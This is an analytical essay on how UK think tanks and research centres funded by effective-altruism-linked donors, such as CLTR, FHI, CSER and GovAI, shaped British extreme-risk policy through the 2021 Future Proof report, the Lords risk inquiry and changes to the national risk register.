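# Longtermist organisations in UK resilience policy and the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

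## The organisations, their funders and the UK system for assessing national risks

Between 2021 and 2023 a small group of British research centres and think tanks tried to persuade the UK government to prepare for rare catastrophes, including engineered pandemics and accidents with advanced AI. They set out their main proposals in the June 2021 report *Future Proof*. In November 2023 the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned its AI taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Several of the groups received money from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. Critics argue that a narrow network with unusual beliefs about the far future came to set public policy. Others answer that the groups had been giving much the same advice for years, and that ministers started listening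 because of Covid-19 and ChatGPT.

### Longtermism, effective altruism and extreme risk

Effective altruism developed around a few Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill, who asked how much good a charitable donation does and how a donor could do more with the same money. Much of the movement's giving still goes to global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, counts clinical trials of a malaria vaccine and campaigns against factory farming among its achievements, alongside its grants for AI safety. Its staff compare causes on three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). Rare catastrophes score well on importance and neglectedness, but tractability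 is harder to show, and the staff concede that formal cost-effectiveness analysis helps less when the goal is, say, to reduce the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Suppose one disaster kills 99% of humanity and another kills everyone. Someone who cares only about people now alive will think the second slightly worse, but a longtermist will think it far worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Longtermism is narrower than effective altruism, since many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare and need not take a position on the long-term future.

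An existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count under the second part of this definition, even if everyone survived it. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* defines the term more narrowly, as a threat to the existence of the whole species. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for disasters that do serious damage across the world, whether or not humanity recovers.

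*Future Proof* uses the term "extreme risk", which covers both of these. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published the report, and its *About* page defines extreme risks as "high impact threats with global reach". The page's examples include natural or AI-engineered pandemics, AI-driven threats to democracies, and major accidents with AI in critical infrastructure. CLTR also counts nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts as extreme risks, but does not currently focus on them.

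Working on extreme risks is poor evidence that someone is a longtermist, because people have other reasons to worry about those risks. A bad pandemic would kill people who are alive today, and CLTR publicly argues that resilience works as an insurance policy, which appeals to taxpayers with no opinion about the far future. Longtermism gives people another reason to care and changes how much weight they give the very worst outcomes.

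### The four organisations

CLTR works closest to government. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both former officials, founded it in about 2020. It was previously called Alpenglow, according to contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. According to CSER's biographies of them, Mercer is a lawyer who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office. The think tank advises on AI, biosecurity and risk management. Its staff comment on draft policy, run workshops and help place outside experts in government. It is still operating, and donors supported it again in 2026.

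The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an academic institute at Oxford, in 2005. Its researchers studied risks from advanced AI and from biology, as well as how present choices affect humanity's long-run prospects, which they called macrostrategy. FHI was open throughout the events of 2021 to 2023 and closed in April 2024.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre of the University of Cambridge, was founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, which funds the post of CSER's director. According to the project summary in *University of Cambridge*, the institute's page for a $1,000,000 grant, its support paid for a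 full five-year position, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a programme inside FHI and became a separate organisation in 2021. It researches how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and it trains people for careers in the field. The training may be its more lasting contribution to Whitehall. GovAI (2025) lists the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places where alumni of its programmes went that year. GovAI is active and has opened a London office.

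GovAI's ties to industry raised concerns about conflicts of interest early on. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its board of advisers while he was head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles need careful attention. Its rule was that staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest should stay out of the decision, and that those with a strong one should not offer an opinion either. This rule protects GovAI's internal decisions but does little to address the wider complaint that people who advise governments on AI companies and people who work for those companies know each other well.

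### Who pays for them

One of the two main sources of money is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, a changing group of assessors recommends grants, and wealthy donors pay for them. Tallinn is the main donor. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. His priorities guide the assessors, who may also recommend grants outside those priorities.

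The table adds up SFF's recommendations for the four organisations by the year of the funding round.

| Round | CLTR | GovAI | CSER | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | $90,000 | – |
| 2020 | – | – | $20,000 | $248,000 |
| 2021 | $1,898,000 | $861,000 | $182,000 | $495,000 |
| 2022 | $908,000 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $829,000 | $121,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | $1,083,000 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | $527,000 | $60,000 | – | – |
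| 2026 | $432,000 | $552,000 | – | – |
| Total | $5,677,000 | $1,594,000 | $292,000 | $743,000 |

The figures for CSER and FHI include grants for joint work with BERI. The totals exclude matching pledges, which donors pay only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds, these pledges were worth up to $688,000 for CLTR and $970,000 for GovAI. The totals also include money from donors other than Tallinn. For example, the Future of Life Institute gave $769,000 of CLTR's 2023 total. In 2021 SFF also recommended a grant of $171,000 from Tallinn to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers.

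CLTR relied heavily on Tallinn's funding in the years when it was establishing its reputation. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the effective altruism movement's central charities, received the first three grants on CLTR's behalf, about $2.8 million in all. This arrangement is not especially significant, since young organisations often need an established charity to take in donations for them. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, later did the same for CLTR. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry also lists $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation and more than £1 million from an unnamed private foundation whose main interests were impact investing, social responsibility and poorer countries. The size of that last sum suggests that CLTR did not rely on effective altruist money alone.

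The other main source is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Most of the money it distributes comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. FHI received the most, with eight listed grants totalling about $20.4 million. More than half of that came in a single package. According to its *Future of Humanity Institute* page of July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years and had committed $12,250,810 of it. Part of the package was for keeping and hiring staff in the programme that became GovAI.

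GovAI has said that most of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, and the individual grants bear this out:

- $450,000 in about May 2020, through BERI, for visiting researchers (Open Philanthropy);
- $2,537,600 over two years, apparently from December 2021, through the Centre for Effective Altruism (Open Philanthropy);
- a later $3,000,000 for general support, a sum that the funder revised in July 2024 (Good Ventures);
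- $1,000,000 in November 2024 and about $3.4 million in February 2025, each in two parts (Open Philanthropy);
- $2,800,000 in June 2025 (Good Ventures' *GovAI*).

These come to about $13.2 million, and they are not the whole list.

Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes a grant to CLTR of £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years from August 2024, plus up to £3 million to match what CLTR raised from others. Because the grant came nine months after the Bletchley summit, it cannot explain how CLTR came to do its earlier work, though it may show that Open Philanthropy liked that work.

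Money from Tallinn helped to sustain all four organisations, and money from Moskovitz helped to sustain three of them. This does not establish that either man chose what the organisations told ministers. A donor can pick people who already agree with him, and their advice would then look the same whether or not he ever gave an instruction.

### Who accepts the label

"Effective altruist" is a description some people choose for themselves and others have had to deny, so it needs some care.

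Membership of a research centre does not show whether someone is an effective altruist. At CSER, Haydn Belfield, a researcher who co-wrote *Future Proof*, identifies as one, while Luke Kemp, a research affiliate, does not. David Krueger, a Cambridge AI researcher who joined the government's taskforce in 2023, has described himself as close to the movement but not quite part of it. The government said that year that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative in preparing the summit, was not part of the movement's core.

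The organisations are more guarded. On its origins page, CLTR acknowledges a debt to "some of the ideas of effective altruism", chiefly the search for important, neglected and tractable problems. It lists this alongside other influences, including private-sector risk management, civil service reform and social justice, and calls itself independent and non-partisan. This partial acceptance is probably a fair account of a body run by former civil servants. Neither SFF's description of its purpose nor Coefficient Giving's announcement of its new name uses "effective altruism" as a label for the funder itself. However, Open Philanthropy used to have a Committee for Effective Altruism Support, whose members' combined judgments set the size of the 2020 grant to GovAI. According to a second Open Philanthropy page titled *Future of Humanity Institute*, the committee also reviewed $939,263 for doctoral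 posts at FHI in February 2020. It is therefore accurate to describe all four organisations as "funded by donors linked to effective altruism", but the evidence does not support calling CLTR or CSER an "effective altruist organisation".

### The national risk registers

The system these groups wanted to change starts with a secret document. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the UK. Officials compile it with help from government scientists, the intelligence agencies, the devolved administrations and outside experts, several hundred people in all. For the assessment that they finished in autumn 2022 they used some 25,000 pieces of data, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the guide to the 2023 edition of the public version. (The Cabinet Office is the department that coordinates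 the rest of government.)

The National Risk Register (NRR), first published in 2008, is the public version of the government's classified risk assessment. The 2023 edition covers 89 risks under nine themes, including terrorism, cyber attacks, accidents, natural hazards, and human, animal and plant health. Central government and local resilience forums use the classified assessment for planning. The forums, 38 in England and four in Wales, bring together the emergency services and other local bodies to prepare for disasters. Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. The NRR is intended not for the general public but for people who plan for emergencies without access to the classified assessment: businesses, voluntary groups, operators of power or water networks, and academics who might challenge the assessment.

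For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario and judge its likelihood and impact. The scenario is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations, and is meant for planning rather than prediction. For a long time the pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, because officials assumed that a flu plan would largely work for any other airborne disease. After Covid-19 they replaced it with a more general scenario. Officials also plan for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or contaminated land, so that the country has some plan for emergencies nobody listed.

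The register covers only acute risks, which are discrete events needing an emergency response. Chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that do gradual damage, go through a separate process. The 2023 method also has short horizons of five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks.

Some of the risks that concern CLTR fit this scheme easily. An engineered pandemic is an acute event, and so is an AI failure that shuts down a power grid. The gradual handover of important decisions to AI, another of CLTR's examples, looks more like a chronic risk and has no obvious place in the public register. Officials discard highly unlikely variations at an early stage, which is liable to exclude the outcomes that interest existential-risk researchers most, those from which nobody recovers.

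## The Future Proof report of 2021

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) gave the UK government nineteen recommendations for the following twelve months, aimed at disasters that could be worse than Covid-19. CLTR published the report on 2 June 2021, as the country was coming out of lockdown and the Treasury was preparing a spending review, which sets departments' budgets for the years ahead.

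### The authors and their timing

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, led the work with CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. Ord had published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the year before, and had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, all of FHI, contributed the biosecurity section. Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung, a policy adviser at OpenAI who later joined the government's AI Safety Institute, contributed the AI section. Sam Hilton, a CSER affiliate, covered risk management, and Haydn Belfield of CSER covered research funding. Leung was the only one employed outside the four organisations, and sat on CLTR's board.

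Seven people endorsed the report in its opening pages:

- Des Browne, a former defence secretary
- Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister
- Pauline Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy
- Wera Hobhouse, an MP
- Toby Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission
- Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official
- Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER

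Browne was a visiting researcher at CSER, so he and Rees were not really outsiders. Praise from the other five is better evidence that the report's case appealed to people outside the research centres, though they may have supported its general aim without agreeing with its details.

Future Proof was well timed. In March 2021 the government had published its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy, which promised a national resilience strategy and more attention to unlikely catastrophes. Officials were also working on an AI strategy and a biosecurity review, and external reviewers were examining how the government compiled the NSRA. Ministers had already opened the subject, so Ord and colleagues only needed to get specific proposals into documents that officials were already writing. They compared the moment to 1945, when Britain came out of a disaster willing to build the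 NHS and national insurance, and warned that the public's appetite for change would fade, much as immunity fades after an infection.

### What they asked for

The contributors rated how much attention the government already gave each field. Green meant extensive attention compared with the other fields, amber meant some, and red meant almost none. Biosecurity had the worst rating, amber to red. AI and risk management were amber, while research was green to amber. The contributors used their own judgement rather than a scoring formula. The ratings measure attention and are a poor guide to how much money a field needs, since research had the best rating and the largest funding request.

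The report concentrates on AI and biosecurity on the grounds that policymakers neglect the extreme risks from these fields more than those from climate change and nuclear weapons. Ord's estimates of how likely each risk is also support this focus. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021), a working paper behind much of the report, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. It puts the chance from nuclear war and from climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

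These estimates rank threats by their chance of ending humanity's prospects altogether. The science writer Tom Chivers, who welcomed the report, similarly wrote that climate change and nuclear weapons are very likely to cause awful disasters but less likely to cause extinction (Chivers, 2021). A reader who cares mostly about deaths in the next few decades could accept all of Ord's numbers and still put nuclear war first. Ord's working paper proposed a government unit for extreme climate change, to deal with a roughly 5% chance of warming above six degrees, but *Future Proof* makes no separate climate recommendation.

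The table lists the recommendations, with costs where the report gives them.

| Field | Recommendation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Make one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats | £1m a year |
| | Offer a prize for clinical metagenomics | £3m once |
| | Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council and appoint a liaison officer | £1m a year |
| | Screen all DNA synthesis and regulate synthesis machines | – |
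| AI | Track and anticipate progress in AI | £0.6m a year |
| | Bring technical AI experts into government | £1.5m a year |
| | Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | – |
| | Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £0.2m a year |
| | Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | – |
| Risk management | Reform the NSRA, adopt "three lines of defence" and appoint a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3m a year |
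| | Lead international work on extreme risks | – |
| | Create a red team to run disaster exercises | £0.8m a year |
| | Lower the Treasury's discount rate | – |
| | Create a Defence Software Safety Authority | £5m a year |
| | Evaluate how to protect the electricity grid | – |
| Research | Provide free computing power for socially beneficial AI and AI safety research | £35m a year |
| | Fund more AI safety research | – |
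| | Fund more applied biosecurity research | – |
| | Improve long-term forecasting and planning | – |

The annual items add up to £53.4 million, about two-thirds of which is for computing power. The other items total £18.4 million a year. Chivers put the whole package at less than £50 million a year, which is slightly too low for the items as listed.

The costings are rough. In his working paper, Ord splits his £8.26 million for risk management into £4.12 million for the new structure and £4.14 million to fund other proposals. Nearly all of those proposals, including the red team and the AI experts, also have their own price in *Future Proof*, so the report seems to count about £4 million twice. The defence software authority costs £538,000 a year in the working paper and £5 million in the report. Errors of this size matter less than the lack of any price for nine recommendations, because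 a serious programme of AI safety or biosecurity research could easily cost more than everything else on the list.

Academic researchers often cannot afford the computing power that modern AI experiments require, and Ord and colleagues thought this had skewed the field towards short-term aims. The £35 million fund they proposed would have paid for safety research and independent checks on commercial systems, as well as medical and energy applications, so only part of it was for extreme risk. They wanted separate funding for four technical problems: getting AI systems to learn the goals people intend, making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions, understanding how they work internally, and proving that a system is safe enough for uses where failure would be very serious.

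Metagenomic sequencing reads the DNA of every organism in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. Ordinary tests look for a disease that a doctor already suspects, whereas this method could flag a virus nobody has seen before. Ord and colleagues say it would have shown that the virus behind Covid-19 most closely matched SARS but differed enough to be a separate pathogen. Each sample would cost about £100. The £3 million prize would go to the first team to build software that turns the raw data into results a clinician could use. Future Proof claims that prizes are about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects, partly because entrants overestimate their chances of winning. The losing teams would therefore bear some of the cost that taxpayers save.

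Other proposals needed little or no money. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check each order for dangerous pathogens. The Ministry of Defence would drop a definition of "autonomous" that required a weapon to understand "higher-level intent", a standard that no system in development could meet. The ministry would also investigate how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

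The recommendation in Future Proof closest to longtermism was to change the Treasury's discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits when officials compare policies. At the standard 3.5% a year, £100 of benefit in thirty years counts for about £36 today. Part of the rate reflects "pure time preference", which makes a benefit count for less only because it comes later. Future Proof proposed setting that part to zero and making the whole rate fall faster over long periods. This would strengthen the case for any policy with distant benefits, such as a flood barrier, so a minister could support it for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

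### Three lines of defence

Future Proof rates Britain's ability to identify risks as reasonably good by international standards. Its main criticism of the NSRA is that the assessment tends to leave out future and low-probability risks. Ord and colleagues also found the NSRA's definition of a reasonable worst-case scenario unclear. They wanted officials to assess vulnerability as well, by asking how well existing plans would cope if a disaster happened.

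The report's most memorable example is an estimate in the public register before Covid-19 that a new infectious disease other than influenza could kill up to 100 people. The number looks terrible in hindsight, but officials had expected a severe pandemic to be influenza. Ord notes in his working paper that pandemic influenza had topped lists of British concerns since swine flu in 2009. The report's other example, that even the influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, is more damaging.

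To fix this, Ord proposed a structure that is standard in finance and other industries. One group manages a risk, a second checks the first group's work, and an independent third group audits the whole system. The electricity grid shows how this would work in government:

1. A small Electrical Grid Risk Unit inside the business department would handle the danger from solar storms, cyber attacks and the like. It would be one of eight units in different departments, each with between two and six civil servants. Ministers would remain accountable for the risks in their departments.
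2. A Chief Risk Officer, supported by an Office of Risk Management, would check whether the department's plan was good enough. The officer could assign a neglected risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for dealing with it.
3. A National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and accountable to Parliament, would make its own assessment of the danger, test the department's plans and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer.

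An oversight committee would bring the three together, and the Chief Risk Officer would report to its chair and to a senior civil servant. The working paper gives annual costs of £2.08 million for the units, £999,000 for the eleven-person central office and £1.02 million for the thirteen-person institute. Ideally, an endowment would protect the institute from later spending cuts.

Ord and colleagues accept that the structure could create silos, but they argue that a lack of clear accountability is the bigger problem, because urgent business always pushes preparation aside unless someone's whole job is risk. This is persuasive, but the design is awkward because an official would hold ministers to account, when civil servants normally answer to them. It would work only with firm backing from the prime minister. Ord recognised this and wrote that the officer would need to be very senior and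 have strong political support. The report also suggests that the institute's head might chair the oversight committee, but the auditor would then help to supervise the person whose work it audits. The report's alternative, a parliamentarian as chair, avoids this problem.

Ord and colleagues also suggested a lighter option, giving the auditing role to the National Audit Office, which already scrutinises public spending but would lack expertise in extreme risks. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* proposed the same model to a House of Lords inquiry. In February 2022, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, again proposed annual meetings of chief risk officers from around the world. The government later reformed parts of its risk system but did not adopt the whole structure.

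### The insurance argument

Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. How prominently the figure appears depends on the audience. It is in the summary of his working paper and in the Future of Humanity Institute's launch statement, where Ord compares the odds to Russian roulette. In *Future Proof* it appears in a box of definitions but not in the executive summary. In *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience article for policymakers, Ord and Dannreuther call it "one rough estimate" and argue only that the danger is too high if the number is even roughly right.

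Future Proof disclosed the one-in-six estimate but did not make its case depend on it. This was sensible, because nobody can check such a number against past cases and it is less alarming over a politician's working life. Spread evenly over a century, one in six comes to about 0.18% a year, or 0.9% over a five-year Parliament.

The executive summary relies instead on Covid-19, which it says cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, and describes the proposals as an insurance policy. In her endorsement, Neville-Jones called the cost of many of the changes a "rounding error" in any spending review.

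The package looks worthwhile at first. If another disaster would cost £300 billion, spending £53.4 million a year is justified as long as it cuts the annual chance of that disaster by at least about 1 in 5,600. If that chance is 1% a year, the package would pay for itself by removing less than 2% of the risk, before counting any lives saved.

However, the £300 billion measures government borrowing. It comes from the difference between two forecasts of the 2020/21 deficit, £55 billion in March 2020 and £394 billion in November. Some of that money went to households and businesses that would otherwise have lost income, so it was not all lost to the country. But the figure leaves out deaths, illness and missed schooling, and an estimate that included them might well be higher.

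A more serious weakness is that the comparison with Covid-19 supports only a small part of the package. The biosecurity proposals cost £2 million a year plus the prize, while the computing fund costs £35 million and would do little to stop a virus. The fund is justified only if AI could cause losses on a similar scale, and Covid-19 is not evidence for that. Chivers supported the case for AI risk with surveys from 2014 and 2016, in which AI researchers gave roughly a one in six chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. He was slightly sceptical of the results because only about a third of those asked had replied, but he thought the risk worth acting on even if the answers were ten times too high.

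The report also gives no estimate of how much any proposal would reduce the risk. With a threshold as low as 1 in 5,600, many other schemes would pass the same test, including extra hospital capacity or larger stocks of protective equipment. The insurance argument is a good reason to spend more on preparation, but a much weaker reason for the government to buy these nineteen things in particular.

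Press coverage of the launch was favourable. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) called the report required reading for world leaders and treated the new post as its most important idea. Matt Clifford, who later helped prepare the Bletchley summit, interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis within days of the launch for a podcast episode also titled *Future Proof*.

The sharpest criticism of the thinking behind the report came from researchers at FHI and CSER themselves. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the dominant way of studying existential risk, which they traced to Nick Bostrom, combines a strong form of longtermism with two other unusual beliefs: that people should explore becoming "posthuman", and that the right act is the one producing the most total wellbeing. Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp also noted that on Bostrom's definition,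 a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress could count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

*Future Proof* borrows some of this vocabulary, and its definition of existential risk closely follows Bostrom's wording. But hardly any of its recommendations depend on his philosophy, and someone who rejects all three beliefs can still want companies to screen DNA orders. Cremer and Kemp's worry applies better to the report's choice of topics and to its proposed institute, where a small group of experts would decide which remote dangers deserved attention. Cremer and Kemp wanted such decisions to be made more democratically. *Future Proof* calls for regular national strategies based on public consultation, and for the institute to answer to Parliament, but it gives the public no part in the institute's own assessments.

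### What became of the proposals

Of the report's recommendations, the one on biosecurity has the clearest history. In December 2020, six months before *Future Proof*, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy called for a dedicated national centre for biosecurity. In March 2021, the government declined to commit to one. Ord and colleagues repeated the request but said the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job instead.

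The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, deals with significant biological risks "no matter how these occur", which is the breadth that *Future Proof* had recommended. According to UK Investor Magazine's *A beneficiary of the new UK Biological Security Strategy*, the strategy included plans for a dedicated minister and a leadership council. The council is the closest the government came to adopting one of *Future Proof*'s biosecurity recommendations as written. Rose, Nelson and colleagues, in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, welcomed the promise of formal leadership and accountability. Nelson and Millett, who both co-wrote that response, had helped to write the 2021 proposals, so their approval is not an independent verdict.

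The proposal for a single responsible body counts as partly adopted. Ministers strengthened central leadership, and the government's progress report for July 2025 to July 2026, the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, describes investment in a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. Ord and colleagues wanted a similarly named centre, but as a single organisation with a role like a think tank's, costing about £1 million a year.

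Metagenomics is another partial success. The same progress report describes new metagenomic surveillance of patients and wastewater, which serves the purpose of the proposed prize by other means. In the previous edition of the implementation report, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that metagenomic sequencing could identify "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few patients who become infected". *Future Proof* contains exactly the same words, which somebody probably copied, directly or through another document. This is good evidence that officials had adopted CLTR's way of explaining the technology, but weaker evidence that the report caused the government to fund it.

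Covid-19 would have pushed any government in this direction. The new pandemic strategy has around £1 billion in backing, far more than anything in the 2021 costings. *Future Proof* acknowledges that a 2018 biological security strategy had already recognised accidental and deliberate threats. McFadden (2024) told Parliament in October that the new Labour government had adopted its Conservative predecessor's strategy. Other groups were also pressing for change. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change's *Strengthening UK’s biosecurity strategy is critical for national security of UK* (2025) called for changes to Whitehall's structures and faster delivery, which suggests that it was still not settled who should be in charge.

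The government took longer to act on the AI proposals, doing so two years after the report, when ChatGPT had changed the politics of AI. The taskforce of 2023 and the institute that grew out of it gave the government its own technical AI staff and a means of testing new models. This meets much of what Ord and colleagues wanted on expertise and tracking progress, so both proposals count as partly adopted. However, Future Proof had suggested a scheme like TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in Congress, and a monitoring team inside an existing body such as the Alan Turing Institute.

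The evidence is thinner for the computing fund, the commitment on nuclear weapons, DNA screening, and the proposals on AI safety funding and forecasting, but it does not show that any of them were ignored. If ministers did act on the first two, the report was not their only source of such advice. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended subsidised computing power for researchers earlier in 2021, and had urged the US government to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

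## The Lords inquiry and the changes to the UK risk registers

The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning in October 2020, and it was still examining how the government prepares for disasters when Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof*. The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021. Like *Future Proof*, it called for a Government Chief Risk Officer and a thorough reform of the NSRA. Officials changed parts of the NSRA's method in 2022 and released a much longer public register in August 2023. They did not create the Chief Risk Officer post, and they left AI out of the register's list of assessed risks.

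### The committee and its witnesses

The Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot chaired the twelve-member committee. It heard 85 witnesses between November 2020 and June 2021 and received 99 written submissions. The members said they investigated when they did because of Covid-19, which is a sufficient explanation. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which SFF recommended for a grant in 2021, is not on the list of witnesses. All-party groups have no formal power to start an inquiry, so any part it played would have been informal lobbying.

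CSER had closer ties to the committee. Its co-founder Lord Rees and two of its visiting researchers, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, were members, and all three declared the connection. Lord Rees and Lord Browne endorsed *Future Proof* while the committee was still taking evidence on the same questions. Two more of *Future Proof*'s seven endorsers, Oliver Letwin and Lord Harris, appeared as witnesses, and the committee quoted both repeatedly. Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of FHI and Simon Beard of CSER also gave evidence in person. Ord, Gregory Lewis, Sam Hilton and CSER were among those who submitted written evidence.

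The members also had a less visible way to influence officials. They read one of the two classified versions of the NSRA in June 2021 and held two private conversations with ministers about possible changes to it, but outsiders cannot tell what they suggested.

These connections show how the research centres' ideas could reach the committee, but not why it accepted some of them. FHI and CSER supplied three of the 85 oral witnesses. Many more came from insurance, energy, the emergency services and the armed forces, and in one session all the witnesses were novelists. The specialist adviser, David Alexander, was a professor of disaster reduction at University College London. Another Cambridge centre, CSIC, which works on infrastructure and construction, also had a member on the committee, its founding head Lord Mair. CSIC's *Government responds to Select Committee report considering risk assessment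 and risk planning* describes him citing the inquiry at the centre's strategy day.

In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the committee, Ord proposed a senior post of Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks. He also reported that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, roughly 60% of his whole plan's annual cost, and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. The independent institute would be able to raise its own money, and its thirteen staff would include a head of fundraising.

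On these terms, the institute could have audited the government's handling of extreme risks with money and staff from the community that had proposed it. Ord was open about this. An auditor that relies on donors with firm views about which risks matter is not independent in the ordinary sense, though private donors do fund plenty of respectable research. Ministers did not set up the institute, so they never had to confront the problem.

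Ord attached extracts from a paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon, both research affiliates at CSER. They argued that the NSRA neglected risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate and paid too much attention to recent events. They also pointed out that the government had no set process for checking whether departments' plans were good enough. The committee agreed on both points. It also heard from Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the NSRA, who said that independent challenge was probably his highest priority for the next round.

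CSER's researchers also looked beyond human extinction. In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, Whittlestone and Hobson discussed both existential risks and the relationship between extreme risk and global justice.

### What the committee recommended

The committee's main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside government departments, led by the Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set preparedness standards, audit departments against them and produce its own analysis of how well prepared the country was.

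Letwin made the best case for putting this job outside a ministry. He argued that a resilience minister would never be senior enough to make the chancellor and prime minister spend money on something that wasn't happening yet instead of on current problems. He wanted an independent body with legal powers to keep drawing attention to the problem and report on the government's progress every year. He explains well why preparation loses out in budget negotiations, but an outside body could only embarrass ministers into spending, not force them to.

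The Lords' design differed from Ord's in two ways. Ord proposed separating supervision from auditing, so that his institute could criticise the Chief Risk Officer as well as the departments. The Lords would have given both jobs to one office, with Parliament overseeing it through annual debates and a new joint committee. Ord also wanted the Chief Risk Officer to take over the NSRA, whereas the Lords would have left it with the Cabinet Office team that already produced it.

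For the NSRA itself, the committee wanted officials to:

- look five years ahead instead of two, and add a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks;
- compare a risk's impact with the country's vulnerability to it, as well as with its likelihood;
- write several scenarios for risks that could take very different forms;
- examine how one failure could cause others;
- publish the less secret version of the assessment, except where national security prevented it.

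Much of the report has little to do with existential risk, although most of these requests would suit someone worried about it. The committee defined extreme risks broadly enough to include regional disasters. One of its case studies was the Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire, where a damaged spillway led to the evacuation of about 1,500 people in 2019. The committee also made detailed recommendations about local resilience forums, volunteers and out-of-date government web pages, and it wanted a regular public brochure like Sweden's *If crisis or war comes*. It argued mainly for general resilience, the ability to cope with shocks nobody has predicted, whereas Ord's plan focused more on making particular officials responsible for particular catastrophes.

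The UK Government published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* in March 2022. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report, but that agreement committed them to very little.

### How the NSRA scored a risk

Before the 2022 reforms, officials scored each risk from one to five for likelihood and for impact, with each extra point meaning a tenfold increase. Likelihood was the chance that a scenario would happen in the next two years. Impact covered human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations. John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, said that officials averaged the scores for the different kinds of harm and that he did not think the result was meaningful. Officials then plotted the risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. A lead department had to prepare for each risk,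 but the Cabinet Office had no power to audit its plans.

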